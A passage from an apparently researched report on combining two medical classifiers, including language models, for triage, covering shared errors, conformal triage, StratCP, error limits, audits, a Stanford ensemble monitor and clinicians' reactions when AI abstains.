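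The error rates are weak evidence about today's strongest models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are small, GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is neither large nor recent. The researchers also did not set one model to be strict and the other lenient, as the agreement rule requires. Some of the apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed the labels, and two researchers, who were not acting as clinicians, changed 38% of them.

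The researchers had also selected messages to include more signs of serious illness than usual. In ordinary correspondence, where urgent cases are rarer, the classifiers would probably be correct even less often when they agreed on "urgent" and more often when they agreed on "self-care".

### Larger and newer models

Wind and colleagues also combined language models in groups of three and counted the questions on which all three chose the same wrong answer. This happened on 5.9% of questions when the models had no reference material and on 6.5% when they received text retrieved from a radiology website. The table converts the published percentages into counts out of 200 questions.

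| Three models | No reference text: wrong majority answers | No reference text: unanimous errors | Retrieved text: wrong majority answers | Retrieved text: unanimous errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, three developers | 27 | 9 | 28 | 11 |
| Large, three developers | 29 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| Mixed sizes, three developers | 40 | 9 | 27 | 12 |
| Mixed sizes, all Qwen | 40 | 15 | 35 | 11 |

When every model received the same retrieved passages, the large models were unanimous on 18 of their 26 wrong answers. Their majority answer was correct for 174 questions, so even if all 174 were unanimous, more than 9% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The passages reduced the large models' total errors by three but increased their unanimous errors by four. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they show how a change can improve average accuracy while leaving more errors unreviewed.

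Newer models have done better. Chatrath and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to create reference answers for their 750 cases, and all three gave the same answer in 556 (74%). Disagreement between the models was a useful warning that an answer might be wrong. Clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous answers in a sample they checked, but with only 18 of the 24 majority answers where one model had dissented.

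The perfect score on the sample of 46 unanimous answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. The clinicians worked from the models' reports and did not search the patient records themselves, so they could easily have overlooked evidence that all three models missed. The models also had detailed decision criteria that clinicians had reviewed for each type of question, and many clinical tasks would not have such criteria.

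The majority answers then became the standard for scoring the 16 systems, including GPT-5.5. If the three labelling models shared an error that the checks did not catch, a system that repeated it would have been marked correct. A hospital that used language models to label its own test patients would have the same problem and undercount the errors it was looking for.

### Different developers or different inputs

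There is only weak evidence that buying the two classifiers from different developers reduces shared mistakes. All five pairs in the triage study combined models from different companies. In the radiology experiment, the three Qwen models made more unanimous errors than two of the mixed groups without reference text, but no more than any mixed group with retrieved text.

Giving the two classifiers different inputs is more promising. Adding clinical notes made COMPOSER's sepsis alarms much more precise, but that result does not show how many errors the notes and the structured records shared, so a hospital still has to count them. The two sources may also not be fully separate. If a nurse copies a wrong temperature into both the chart and the notes, both models receive the same mistake.

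### Accepting agreement for some labels only

When both classifiers agree, a hospital can accept the kinds of answers that prove reliable and review the rest. Zhou and Li suggest that agreed "self-care" answers might be accepted automatically and audited, while clinicians should see everything the models label urgent or an emergency.

In their data, this would have reduced the number of wrong labels accepted from 75–90 to 1–7, depending on the pair. The queue would have been much longer, because clinicians would have had to review 75% to 84% of messages instead of 32% to 43%. The remaining errors are few but serious, because in each one the system would tell a patient to manage at home when they needed at least an appointment. For the Llama and Qwen pair in the third row of the table, 66 of 72 agreed "self-care" labels were correct, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 96%.

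The choice is starker with only two labels. In the reconstructed sepsis results, accepting only the agreed positives without review would mean clinicians see all 10 missed cases, but they would have to review 816 of the 863 patients. Accepting only the agreed negatives would require 278 reviews, but clinicians would see none of the 10 missed cases. Accepting the agreed negatives without review accounts for nearly all the saved work, but they contain the most dangerous errors, so reviewing a selected part of them is more practical than reviewing all or none.

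### Checking uncertain negatives

One way to select negative results for review is by uncertainty. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, combined several models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Sending the most uncertain 5% of negative results to human readers reduced the number of missed cases by 29%. The other 71% of missed cases were among the less uncertain negatives, which were not sent for review.

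Tan and colleagues' best measure of uncertainty was how close the models' average score was to the threshold. It found more missed cases than a measure of how widely the scores differed. If every model gives a probability of 50%, the scores do not differ, even though every model is unsure. The agreement rule has the same weakness because it checks only whether the two answers match.

In the sepsis study, the same check would add about 29 reviews. If it found the same share of missed cases as in the eye photographs, it would catch about three of the 10, or about one for every 10 added reviews. That is a guess until someone tries it on sepsis data. A check that used only the high-recall classifier's score would be the same as lowering that classifier's threshold. The check adds information only if it also uses the high-precision classifier's score, so that clinicians review patients who came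 close to both thresholds before those who came close to only one.

In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues replaced the fixed uncertainty cut-off with a small network that learns when a group of three or five image models is likely to be wrong. Across 12 sets of medical images, they report that this reduced the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, by an average of 68% compared with a standard confidence cut-off. At the thresholds they used, the benefit was often fewer referrals rather than fewer errors. On one set of COVID-19 chest X-rays, five models with the network referred 4.3% of images instead of 9.5%, with almost identical accuracy on the rest. On CT scans for bleeding in the brain, about 5% of the accepted answers were wrong with either method.

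DEGRE's network takes two inputs, labelled confidence and disagreement, which are both calculated from the models' average prediction. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, each can be calculated from the other. Two models that give probabilities of 90% and 10% have the same average as two that both give 50%, so DEGRE cannot distinguish models that disagree from models that are both uncertain. Its results therefore do not show that using disagreement improves on a confidence cut-off alone.

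For language models, confidence may be too unreliable to use without a local test. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how stable the answer was when they repeated a question. Without reference material, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for errors that could seriously harm a patient. Chatrath and colleagues studied the confidence that newer systems state in their reports. It differed from actual accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average for Claude Sonnet 5, but by 25 or more for three Gemini models. Sonnet 5 still stated 90% confidence in its wrong answer about the patient with liver disease.

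### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

A separate check can send patients or images unlike those in the training data to a clinician before anyone uses the classifiers' answers. Confidence alone is a poor substitute for this check. In three of the image sets that Nguyen Hong and colleagues analysed, the standard confidence cut-off rejected no unfamiliar images. A method designed to detect them rejected 14, 28 and 14, and DEGRE rejected 9, 18 and 15. The researchers do not give the total number of unfamiliar images, so the share that each method caught is unknown.

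Tan and colleagues got better results with uncertainty scores, which were higher for most unrelated pictures than for retinal photographs. But the unrelated pictures showed everyday objects. A retinal photograph from a new camera, or of a rare disease, would be much harder to recognise as unfamiliar.

Simple rules are a reasonable start for records of vital signs and blood tests. The hospital can send a patient to review if a required measurement is missing, a value lies outside the range in the training data, or the patient belongs to a group that the developers excluded, such as people with pacemakers in the heart rate studies. These rules catch only the problems that someone has listed, so they would have missed the patient with liver disease unless the list had included a test of the abdominal fluid.

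## Setting an error limit for agreed cases and checking that it holds

A hospital needs to decide how many errors it will accept before it can check whether to trust the classifiers when they agree. For example, it might require 95% confidence that no more than 0.5% of agreed negatives have the condition.

Emergency medicine already uses such limits. In *Risk Stratification Using High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin T*, Chapman, Sandeman and colleagues (2020) describe how their group chose a cut-off for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. They looked for the highest level below which 99.5% of patients had no heart attack or cardiac death within 30 days. That level classed two thirds of patients as low risk and was wrong about fewer than 1 in 200 of them. For blood clots in the lung, the trial protocol *MOdified DIagnostic strateGy to safely ruLe-out pulmonary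 embolism In the emergency depArtment* requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of missed clots to stay below 1.85%. Limiting the upper end is safer than limiting the measured rate, because a small study can measure a low rate by luck. If a study misses one clot in 200 patients, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be above 2%.

### How many labelled patients a limit requires

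Suppose a hospital checks *n* agreed negatives against a reliable diagnosis and finds no misses. If the false omission rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the 95% upper bound on the rate as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For more than about 30 patients, the bound is close to 3/*n*, so confirming a limit of 0.5% requires checking about 600 agreed negatives and finding no misses.

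Each miss raises the number required.

| Misses found | Agreed negatives needed for a 0.5% limit | Agreed negatives needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 7,750 |

In the reconstructed results of the sepsis study by Balaji and colleagues, about 585 patients were agreed negatives, and 10 of them had sepsis. Even if none had, 585 patients would be slightly too few to confirm a 0.5% error limit.

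A test of 600 patients will also reject many pairs that meet the limit. In the worked example of 10,000 patients, the false omission rate was 0.13% with independent errors and 0.33% in the nested case, both below the 0.5% limit. Yet the chance of finding no misses among 600 agreed negatives is only 45% for the pair with independent errors and 14% for the nested pair. Planning for 1,550 patients and allowing up to three misses raises the 45% chance to about 85%. The nested pair would need roughly 9,000 agreed negatives for an 80% chance of passing, because its true rate is close to the limit.

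The hospital has to fix the sample size before it starts. If staff find a miss among the first 600 patients and then extend the sample to 950, the pair gets a second chance to pass by luck, and the 95% confidence no longer holds. Patients from the same hospital also tend to resemble one another, so each one adds less information. The lung-clot trial needed 857 patients by the simple calculation, but 1,234 after its planners allowed for 18 separate emergency departments and some unusable records.

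Checking agreed positives takes fewer patients because hospitals usually tolerate more errors among them. Sixty agreed positives with no false alarms support a precision of at least 95%. The 47 in the sepsis study support only about 94%.

### Why rare conditions are expensive

A fixed limit on the false omission rate becomes easier to meet as a condition becomes rarer, until nearly all the sick patients could be missed without exceeding it. At a prevalence of 1%, the 10,000 patients in the worked example include 100 who are sick, and nearly 8,000 are agreed negatives. A limit of 0.5% would allow about 40 of the 100 sick patients to be missed among those agreed negatives. The limit therefore has to fall with the prevalence, and a lower limit needs a proportionally larger sample to check.

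The alternative is to limit the share of sick patients whom both classifiers miss. If at least one classifier detects the disease in each of 60 sick patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of such patients would be missed by both. Finding 60 sick patients means testing about 300 people at a prevalence of 20%, 1,200 at 5%, 6,000 at 1% and 60,000 at 0.1%. Each person tested needs a reliable diagnosis, including those who look healthy. A hospital can save work by taking extra sick patients from its records, but this leaves out those whom its doctors never diagnosed, who are probably the hardest to classify.

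A limit on the false omission rate and a limit on recall can lead to different cut-offs, as data on troponin show. In *A Single High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin T Strategy for Ruling Out Myocardial Infarction*, the highest cut-off that met the 99.5% standard was 9 ng/L. It ruled out 14,906 patients, of whom 63 had a heart attack or died, a false omission rate of 0.4%. But its recall was 96.2%, so it missed about one event in 26. Only the cut-off of 5 ng/L had a recall above 99%, and it ruled out 8,948 patients. A hospital that required a recall above 99% would therefore have sent about 6,000 more people for further tests.

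### Conformal triage

The sample sizes above are for testing thresholds already chosen. In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024) use the error limits to choose the thresholds. Their method needs no retraining and works with any model that gives each patient a score.

1. The hospital collects labelled local patients who resemble those it will see in future, and runs the model on them.
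2. It chooses a minimum precision and a minimum negative predictive value.
3. For the upper threshold, it starts with the strictest candidate. It counts the errors among the calibration patients who score above it and calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step for as long as the bound stays within the limit.
5. It sets the lower threshold in the same way, using the errors among patients who score below it.

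New patients who score above the upper threshold are classed as high-risk, those below the lower threshold are classed as low-risk, and the rest are uncertain and get no prediction. The confidence bound accounts for the size of the calibration set, so a small set makes the thresholds stricter and the uncertain group larger. The stepwise search prevents the hospital from picking, out of many thresholds, one that performed well only by chance.

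The method guarantees that both groups will meet their targets with a probability the hospital chooses, such as 95%. The hospital divides the remaining 5% risk of failure between the two targets so that the guarantee covers both at once. The guarantee assumes that calibration patients and future patients are exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without changing the statistics. It does not depend on how good the model is, although a poor model leaves more patients uncertain.

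The formula for the confidence bound, as printed, uses the size of the whole calibration set, but only the patients beyond the threshold provide evidence about the bound. Code that follows the printed formula would therefore make the bound too narrow.

#### The head-scan results

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The model was originally built to detect brain haemorrhage, but it also reacted to tumours and other serious findings, so they made any major abnormality the target. They calibrated on 3,000 scans labelled from routine radiology reports, then tested on 6,122 more scans of the same kind and on 827 scans labelled by a neuroradiologist with over 30 years' experience.

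The table gives the results for targets of 90% precision and 95% negative predictive value. The three calibrated versions differ in how they combine the scores of a scan's individual slices. A neuroradiologist designed the fixed rule by hand.

| Version | Routine labels: precision | Routine labels: negative predictive value | Routine labels: uncertain | Expert labels: precision | Expert labels: negative predictive value | Expert labels: uncertain |
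|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 90.9% | 94.2% | 3.1% | 100% | 87.3% | 4.2% |
| Logistic regression | 91.4% | 94.7% | 4.8% | 97.9% | 89.3% | 8.2% |
| Slice thresholds | 91.7% | 96.3% | 18.9% | 100% | 94.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed rule | 70% | 96% | 14% | 92% | 94% | 17% |

All three calibrated versions met the precision target. The fixed rule had a precision of 92% on one set and 70% on the other, the kind of drop that local calibration is meant to prevent. For negative predictive value, two calibrated versions fell slightly short of the target on the routine labels, and all three fell short on the expert labels.

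Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the shortfall on the expert set to the calibration labels, because routine reports probably missed abnormalities that the expert found. The calibration would then have counted some of the model's misses as correct negatives. The published results also imply that abnormalities were about twice as common in the expert-labelled scans, so a difference between the patients may have contributed. Under either explanation, the calibration data did not represent the test data, so the guarantee did not apply.

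The study's main claim is that false positives fell from 233 to 8 with only 14% of scans left uncertain, although the published table lists 4.8% for the same settings. The 233 came from a single threshold with a negative predictive value of 95% and a precision of 55%. These figures imply that the high-risk group shrank from about 518 scans to 160, and that its true positives fell from about 285 to 152. If the figures refer to the 6,122 test scans, the low-risk group contained 250 to 300 abnormal scans, nearly half of the total. The method met its error limit, but a negative predictive value of 95% is a weak requirement when only about 10% of scans are abnormal.

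### StratCP

StratCP selects patients for immediate action while limiting the share of wrong selections, and defers the rest. *Act or Defer* (2026), from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, describes it as a layer on top of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. The statistical theory comes from *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022).

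Jin and Candès point out that ordinary conformal prediction can meet its error limit overall while many of its confident answers are wrong. The method gives each case a set of possible answers and guarantees that, say, 90% of all sets contain the right one. In their search for HIV drugs, only 3% of the candidate molecules were active. At the 90% level, about 80% of the molecules that the method confidently labelled active were inactive. The guarantee still held because the confident answers were few, and many of the other sets contained both answers and so could not be wrong. Even at the 99% level, more than 35% of the confident answers were wrong.

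One solution is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the selected cases. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled calibration patients and 100 new ones, and wants at most 5% of its selected positives to be wrong. For each new patient, it calculates a p-value by counting the healthy calibration patients who scored higher, adding one and dividing by 1,001. If only one healthy patient scored higher, the p-value is 2/1,001, or about 0.002. A small p-value means that healthy people rarely score so high.

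The hospital then sorts the new patients by p-value and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is no more than 5% × *k*/100. It selects the *k* patients with the lowest p-values. For example, a p-value of 0.002 is low enough if at least four patients have p-values that low. The cut-off is stricter when few patients in the batch look ill.

StratCP applies this procedure separately to each diagnosis. For each deferred patient, it produces a set of possible diagnoses, calibrated only on earlier patients whom the same rule would have deferred. Deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average, so sets calibrated on all patients would omit their correct diagnosis too often.

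The Zitnik Lab compared StratCP with ordinary conformal prediction on images of eyes and tumours, with an error limit of 5%. For mutations in IDH, a gene that helps to classify brain tumours, 4.6% of StratCP's positive selections were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the ordinary method. For 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP selected an average of 119 patients and the ordinary method 98. The poster *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, by Jin, Moon and Zitnik, estimates that acting on such selections would save 8.7 days of laboratory time and $1,650 for each case of one common brain tumour, and lists prospective trials as future work. A conference abstract also titled *Act or Defer* (2026) extends the method to electronic health records and reports the largest gains for rarer and more serious outcomes.

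The false discovery rate is an average over many calibration sets and many batches of patients. A batch with no selected patients counts as error-free. If StratCP selected nobody on half of all days, a 5% limit would allow an error rate of 10% on the other days.

A limit that holds on average over calibration sets may also fail for the one set a hospital has. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, showed this for ordinary conformal prediction on images of colon tissue. With a target of 90%, the average over many calibration sets was above 90%. But when each set had only 10 images, 19% of the sets gave a result below 85%, and this shortfall disappeared only with 200 images. They note that their criticism generally does not apply to the family of methods behind conformal triage, which directly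 limits the chance of an unlucky calibration set. StratCP's limit holds only on average, so a hospital using it should be more wary of a small calibration set.

### Applying these methods to a pair of classifiers

A hospital can use conformal triage to choose the two thresholds of the agreement rule if it lists pairs of thresholds in advance, starting with the pair that produces the fewest agreed negatives. Staff calculate the upper bound on the false omission rate for each pair in turn, stop when it exceeds the limit, and use the last pair that passed. The first pair must produce at least 600 agreed negatives in the calibration set to pass a 0.5% limit. A similar search sets the limit for agreed positives.

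A hospital that searches every combination for the best one, as in the earlier calculation for a fixed review capacity, needs to correct for the number of combinations it tests. If it tests 20 unsafe pairs and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is well above 5%. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests restores the guarantee but raises the number of agreed negatives required without a miss from 600 to about 1,200.

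StratCP needs a single score, so the hospital has to combine the scores from the two classifiers. It can convert both to ranks to put them on the same scale. The lower of a patient's two ranks then measures the evidence for an agreed positive, because it is high only when both classifiers give high scores. For agreed negatives, the hospital uses the higher rank and limits the share of sick patients among those it filters out. Jin and Candès suggest this use for healthcare. The sets of possible diagnoses that StratCP gives for deferred patients add little when the diagnosis is yes or no, since most would probably contain both answers.

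There are no published results for either method on a pair like this. A hospital that has already fixed its thresholds needs neither method, because it can test the pair directly on 600 or more fresh cases that both classifiers called negative. The methods are worth using when a hospital has several thousand labelled patients and wants the smallest review queue its error limit allows.

### What an average does not promise

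A pair can meet its limit overall and still fail badly in one group, such as the patients on immune-suppressing drugs in the earlier example. The troponin cut-off of 9 ng/L had a negative predictive value of 99.6% overall but 98.6% in patients who had already had a heart attack, so about 1 in 70 of the patients it ruled out in that group was ruled out wrongly. For a related test, *High-Sensitivity Troponin and the Application of Risk Stratification Thresholds* found the same negative predictive value at all ages, but a value below 99.5% in patients with a relevant medical history.

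No statistical method can remove this weakness entirely. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) proves that a method cannot give useful guarantees for every possible subgroup above a certain size without making assumptions about the data. Useful guarantees are possible for a restricted list of subgroups. In practice, the hospital lists the groups it cares about and tests each one, which takes another 600 agreed negatives per group for a 0.5% limit. Small groups will never reach that number, so it may be simpler to send their members to a clinician.

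Guarantees for individual patients are even harder to obtain. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) explains that when patients differ on continuous measurements such as blood pressure, any method that guaranteed a given accuracy for each patient would have to return answers too wide to be useful. Jessica's blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* criticises medical papers that describe conformal methods as giving "personalized" uncertainty. A false omission rate below 0.5% is an average over all agreed negatives. A particular patient in that group might have a much higher risk, so a doctor who notices something worrying should not be reassured by the average.

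### Random audits and later outcomes

Once the rule is in use, agreed negatives no longer get the tests that would show whether the classifiers were right. For example, *Retrospective Single‐Centre Evaluation of Alternative D‐Dimer Thresholds* could not calculate how many clots a blood test missed, because patients with a negative result had no scan.

The hospital can recover some of the missing information by auditing a fixed share of agreed negatives, chosen at random and given the same work-up as patients in the review queue. In the nested example, with 100 patients a day, about 76 are agreed negatives. Auditing 5% of them adds roughly four work-ups a day, so it takes about five months to reach 600 audited patients.

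Audits on this scale cannot confirm a tight limit quickly, but they can reveal a serious failure. Suppose the false omission rate rose from 0.33% to 2%. If the hospital acted whenever it found two or more misses in 150 audits, which take about 40 days, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the rate had not changed, the chance of a false alarm would be about 9%. The auditors need evidence that the classifiers did not use, such as a blood culture or a repeat examination, because rereading the same record may only repeat the classifiers' mistake.

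The hospital can check every agreed negative with little effort by searching its records for patients who afterwards had a positive blood culture, moved to intensive care, returned within days or died within a month. The search may not find missed cases if the patients went to another hospital or recovered because a doctor gave them antibiotics for a different reason. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no harmful events means little without knowing how thoroughly and for how long someone looked. If the search would find only 80% of missed cases, the hospital needs 750 agreed negatives with no known miss, rather than 600, to support a 0.5% limit. Patients can also develop sepsis after the classifiers scored them, so a clinician has to judge which cases were present at the time.

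### The disagreement rate

The disagreement rate can be calculated every day without any diagnoses. In the nested example it is 19.8%, or about 139 of 700 patients a week. If only chance caused variation, nearly all weekly counts would fall between 107 and 170. A count outside that range suggests that something has changed, perhaps a laboratory machine, the mix of patients or one of the models.

A stable disagreement rate is much weaker evidence. Suppose a software update stops sending one laboratory result to both classifiers, and both then miss 60 sick patients they used to flag. These patients move from the agreed positives to the agreed negatives without entering the review queue. Missed patients rise from 25 to 85 in every 10,000 and the false omission rate from 0.33% to 1.1%, but the number of disagreements stays at 1,980. The only visible sign is a drop in agreed positives from about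 28 a week to 23, which is within normal weekly variation.

A fall in prevalence can be almost as hard to detect, because it sharply lowers the precision of agreed positives but barely changes the review rate. Hospitals should also track the numbers of agreed positives and agreed negatives, the share of missing inputs and the proportion of reviewed patients who turn out to be ill. These measures don't replace the audit, because only an audit or a later outcome can show that both classifiers were wrong.

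### Stanford's ensembled monitoring model

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a system that uses agreement to monitor a commercial product while it runs. The product detects brain bleeds on CT scans and gives only a yes or no, without exposing its inner workings. The system runs five neural networks of different designs, trained for the same task on up to 18,370 public scans, and counts how many give the same answer as the product.

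The number of matches determines how far the radiologist should trust the product. Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* reports that the result appears as green, yellow or red. When the product finds bleeding, five matches increase confidence, three or four leave it unchanged, and two or fewer decrease it. When it finds no bleeding, confidence decreases only if there are no matches. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* says a majority is enough for high confidence, but the study required all five.

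The test used 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of them with bleeding. All six models gave the same answer for 1,617 scans (55%). They were right about 1,479 of these and wrong about the other 138. Fang and colleagues list the 138 errors as 21 "positive" and 117 "negative" cases. These labels must refer to the product's answers, because the published counts add up to 1,315 scans with bleeding only if they do. All six models therefore missed the same 117 haemorrhages and raised the same 21 false alarms. Most of the 138 scans showed very subtle bleeding or something that closely resembled it.

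The test set contained far more bleeding than most departments see. The table uses the published counts to estimate the results at lower prevalences.

| Prevalence | False omission rate, product alone | False omission rate, all six agree | Precision, product alone | Precision, all six agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.3% | 6.7% | 87% | 94% |
| 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 74% | 87% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 46% | 66% |

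Agreement cut the false omission rate by more than half at every prevalence. Even at 5% prevalence, however, the rate is nearly twice a limit of 0.5%, with six models in agreement instead of two. Adding networks helped less and less. One measure of how well the monitor found the product's errors stopped improving at about four networks, although another was still rising at five.

Fang and colleagues also weighed the errors that radiologists could correct against the unnecessary reviews. When the product found bleeding, rechecking the low-confidence scans improved accuracy by a relative 4.7% at a prevalence of 30% and a relative 38% at a prevalence of 5%. Fewer than 1% of scans were rechecked needlessly. When the product found no bleeding, rechecking had a clear benefit only at 30% prevalence, where the gain was 3.4% and 1.1% of scans were rechecked needlessly. At 5% prevalence, the gain was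 0.4% and 1.4% of scans were rechecked needlessly.

In the hospital's own data, 35% of inpatient scans showed bleeding, compared with 6.5% of emergency scans. The benefit for negative results would therefore be on the wards, although Stanford Medicine's summary links the favourable 30% figure to emergency departments. The calculation assumes that radiologists correct every error they recheck, but no radiologist used the monitor during the study. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. They suggest tracking agreement levels over days, weeks and months to detect changes in the product, but did not test this.

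### When to recalibrate

An error limit applies to particular versions of both classifiers, with particular thresholds, in one population. The hospital has to test the limit again after any change that affects which patients the two classifiers agree on. When a vendor updates a model, the hospital can run the new version on its stored, labelled patient records before switching, provided those patients still resemble current ones and the vendor did not train on their records. A new laboratory method, a different definition of sepsis or a new group of patients makes the stored records less useful, and the hospital has to label recent patients instead.

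Studies of blood clots show that an error limit met in one setting can easily be exceeded in another. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* compared several ways of using the same blood test to rule out clots in the lung. In primary care, adjusting the cut-off to the patient's estimated risk was as safe as adjusting it to age. Among patients referred to hospital, the risk-adjusted strategies missed clots in 2.1% to 3.1% of the patients they classified as clot-free, compared with 0.7% to 0.8% for the age-adjusted ones. *External validation of the DAYS score for suspected deep vein thrombosis* tested a newer score for clots in the leg on patients whose data had not been used to develop it. The score's failure rate of 2.4% was too high for clinical use.

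Statistical corrections for a changed population exist, but Jessica points out that they work only for types of change specified in advance, so a hospital that does not know what has changed cannot rely on them. While it collects and tests a new sample of patients, the hospital can still use the two classifiers to order the worklist, as long as a clinician sees every patient on it.

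## Organising the clinicians' review

Before the classifiers go into use, a hospital has to decide who will review disagreements and how quickly, what care patients get while they wait, what the reviewer sees on the screen, and who takes over if the queue grows too long. These choices matter as much as the thresholds, because in the reconstructed sepsis results, more patients with sepsis were in the review queue than among those both classifiers flagged.

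### Who reviews, and how soon

The patient's own doctor or nurse can examine the patient and may notice something that neither classifier used, but they are often busy. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians dismissed Epic sepsis alerts that interrupted urgent care, concerned another team's patient or contradicted their own assessment. They also dismissed alerts about patients already being evaluated for sepsis, because these added no new information.

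A dedicated reviewer, such as a nurse who covers the queue for the whole hospital, has no patients of their own to care for and gets regular practice at reviewing. But a reviewer working remotely reads much the same record as the classifiers, and so may find the same patients difficult. As a compromise, the dedicated reviewer could settle the clear cases and send a bedside nurse to the others. Wong and colleagues suggest using bedside nurse screens and team huddles to separate true sepsis alerts from false ones.

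Their data also show how little time reviewers may have. Among patients the Epic model correctly flagged, the typical (median) alert at Oregon Health & Science University came 10.3 hours before sepsis began. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia it came 1.9 hours before, and a quarter of the patients there had less than 45 minutes. Clinicians often suspected sepsis before it began. The typical alert at Emory came only 1.4 hours before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so a two-hour review would have been too late to speed up care for at least half of these patients. A more lenient classifier would flag some patients sooner, but an emergency department should probably still aim to review disagreements within about 30 minutes.

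### While the patient waits

If the review is quick, ordinary care can continue in the meantime. Treating everyone in the queue as positive until a clinician has decided would avoid delay, but it would also give antibiotics to many healthy people. In the nested example of 10,000 patients, the queue contains 175 sick people and 1,805 healthy ones, or about ten healthy people for each sick one.

A better default for sepsis is a standing order that lets a nurse repeat the vital signs and take blood for lactate and culture straight away. The lactate result and the new vital signs may arrive in time to give the reviewer information that the classifiers lacked. In the example, this adds about 20 sets of tests a day, so a hospital with a small laboratory might limit them to the patients with the highest scores.

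### An experiment in which the AI abstained

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested how clinicians behave when software leaves a decision to them. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and showed them real cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. The clinicians judged which, if any, of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, and chose treatments.

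Each clinician judged nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI prediction for every condition. The remaining 134 saw only the predictions that were likely to help them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the others. Before starting, they had to answer a question confirming that the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

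The researchers chose by hand which predictions to hide, so the clinicians' reactions didn't depend on how well any particular method of abstaining worked. The AI made 135 predictions for 45 patients. It was right only 10% of the time on the 28 predictions that could be hidden, and 91% of the time on the other 107. The table covers the clinicians' answers on those 28.

| | No AI | Wrong AI predictions shown | AI abstained |
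|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Missed diagnoses, where the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, where the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Unneeded treatments, where the condition was absent | 38% | 53% | 40% |
| Average difficulty rating (1 to 4) | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Wrong predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, mainly by adding false diagnoses. When the AI abstained instead, clinicians regained most of that accuracy, but they missed 18% more diagnoses (46% instead of 39%) and 35% more treatments than they did without AI. Only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

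Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Despite the test question, some clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. The predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. Clinicians also rated these cases as slightly harder, and the researchers cite evidence that doctors make more diagnostic errors when they switch from quick recognition to slow analysis.

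The experiment was an online survey with no patients at stake. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the difference. But the result undermines the common assumption in simulations of human-AI teams that clinicians judge a returned case as they would have without the software. Any calculation of the review queue's benefit that uses reviewers' accuracy from ordinary practice relies on the same assumption.

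### What "the models disagree" tells a reviewer

Unlike an abstention, a disagreement contains information. In the reconstructed sepsis results, 22% of the patients in the queue had sepsis, compared with 12.5% of all patients. A reviewer who takes a disagreement to mean that nothing was found is therefore mistaken.

Some of the explanations for the extra misses apply less to a pair of sepsis classifiers. The screen shows no predictions for other diseases to distract the reviewer, and the reviewer can see that one classifier labelled the patient positive. However, perceived difficulty could have a stronger effect, since the message describes the case as hard.

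The classifiers' names could also mislead reviewers. A reviewer who learns that the "high-precision" model gave a negative result may give it too much weight, because the name suggests that all the model's results are accurate. High precision means only that its positive results are usually correct. In the worked example, the model misses 40% of sick patients, so its negative result is only weak evidence that a patient flagged by the other classifier is healthy.

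In the nested example, reviewers who catch 80% of the 175 sick patients in the queue miss 35. An 18% increase in misses would raise this to 41, and a 35% increase would raise it to 47. Those 6 to 12 extra misses depend only on how reviewers respond to a message, but they are comparable to the effect of moving a threshold.

A more useful message would give the local risk, for example "about one in five patients with this combination of results had sepsis". Jabbour and colleagues did not test wording like this, so a hospital should try it on old cases with known diagnoses before using it.

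### Which outputs the reviewer should see

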